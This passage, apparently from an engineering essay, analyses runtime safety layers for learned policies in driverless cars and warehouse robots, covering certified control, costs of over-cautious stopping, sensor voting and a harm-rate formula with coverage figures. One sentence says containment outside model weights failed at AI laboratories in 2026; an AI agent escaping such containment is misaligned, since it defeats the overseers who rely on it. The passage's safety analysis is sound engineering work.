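One compromise is to let the complex system find the evidence and a simple checker confirm it. *Certified Control* argues that the classic safety monitor is insufficient for driverless cars, and proposes that the main controller submit evidence that its planned action is safe. The paper evaluates the idea for lidar obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a physical racecar. The approach suits hazards that are hard to find but easy to verify, and would be less useful for judging whether a child is about to run.

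### Too much caution

A designer could respond by making the layer stop the machine whenever anything might be wrong. In Mobileye's example of a residential road with parked vehicles on both sides, the safest car would drive slowly enough to stop for any child who suddenly rode out on an electric bike, and it would block the traffic behind it. An unexpected stop can also cause a crash, as the Waymo that halted on US 101 showed.

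Adding sensors can increase unnecessary braking. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that if a car brakes whenever any of three sensors requests it, unnecessary braking becomes three times as likely. Requiring two of the three to agree would prevent most of that braking but miss more hazards. If each sensor independently missed one hazard in 1,000, the two-sensor rule would miss about three in a million, roughly 3,000 times as many as the one in a billion missed when any sensor can trigger braking.

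In the warehouse fleet of 100 robots, if each robot has three sensors and each sensor causes one false stop per 100 hours, the fleet has 48 false stops a day. If staff responded by switching the layer off for 1 per cent of working hours, and those hours were otherwise typical, 1 per cent of the policy's dangerous actions would happen without protection, however reliable the layer was when switched on.

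Software agents raise the same difficulty, since containment outside the models' weights also failed at AI laboratories in 2026.

### Calculating what remains

Incomplete coverage can still greatly reduce the harm that a learned policy causes. Let D be the rate of policy actions that would cause serious harm if nothing intervened, and k the share of those actions that the layer can detect and stop when it works. Let q be its probability of failure on those demands, and S the rate of serious harm from its own stops. Then

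harm rate = D × (kq + 1 − k) + S

Hours with the layer switched off count as uncovered. Suppose the policy takes one hazardous action per 1,000 hours, the layer fails to stop one in 10,000 of the hazardous actions it covers, and its stops cause no harm.

| Share covered | Serious injuries per million hours |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0.1 |

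The layer has to cover slightly more than 99.9 per cent of dangerous actions to meet the warehouse robot's target of one per million hours. At 99 per cent coverage, making the layer 100 times as reliable would hardly change the result.

The value of q must come from situations in which the policy fails. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) handles a similar dependence by giving a driving policy separate failure rates. In one experiment, the rate is 10⁻⁶ when the car detects a hazard correctly and 10⁻³ when it doesn't. If the car missed one hazard in 100, the average rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Using 10⁻⁶ for every hazard would then underestimate the risk by a factor of 11.

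If the target is one injury per million hours and the maker reserves 0.3 of that for harmful stops and failures of the layer, including those it shares with the policy, then actions the layer doesn't cover may cause at most 0.7 injuries per million hours. By the rule of three, showing this from injury-free operation alone would take 4.3 million hours, compared with 3 million for the robot as a whole. So partial coverage doesn't shorten a direct test, but it lets the policy make far more of the mistakes that the layer can catch, and it leaves a narrower set of hazards that engineers can test deliberately.

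For example, suppose putting objects too near an edge is the only uncovered hazard, a robot places ten objects an hour, and one bad placement in 1,000 causes a serious injury. The policy can then misplace no more than about one object in 14,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 43,000 placements without a bad one, which the fleet would complete in under three days.

That saving depends on the ratio of one injury per 1,000 bad placements, which needs its own evidence and would probably be different in a kindergarten. The maker also has to allow for doubt in each part of the calculation. If four separate bounds each have 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all four hold is only 80 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent requires 98.75 per cent confidence in each bound, which increases the multiplier from 3.00 to 4.38. The placement test won't reveal an uncovered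 hazard that nobody has listed, but a count of all injuries might.
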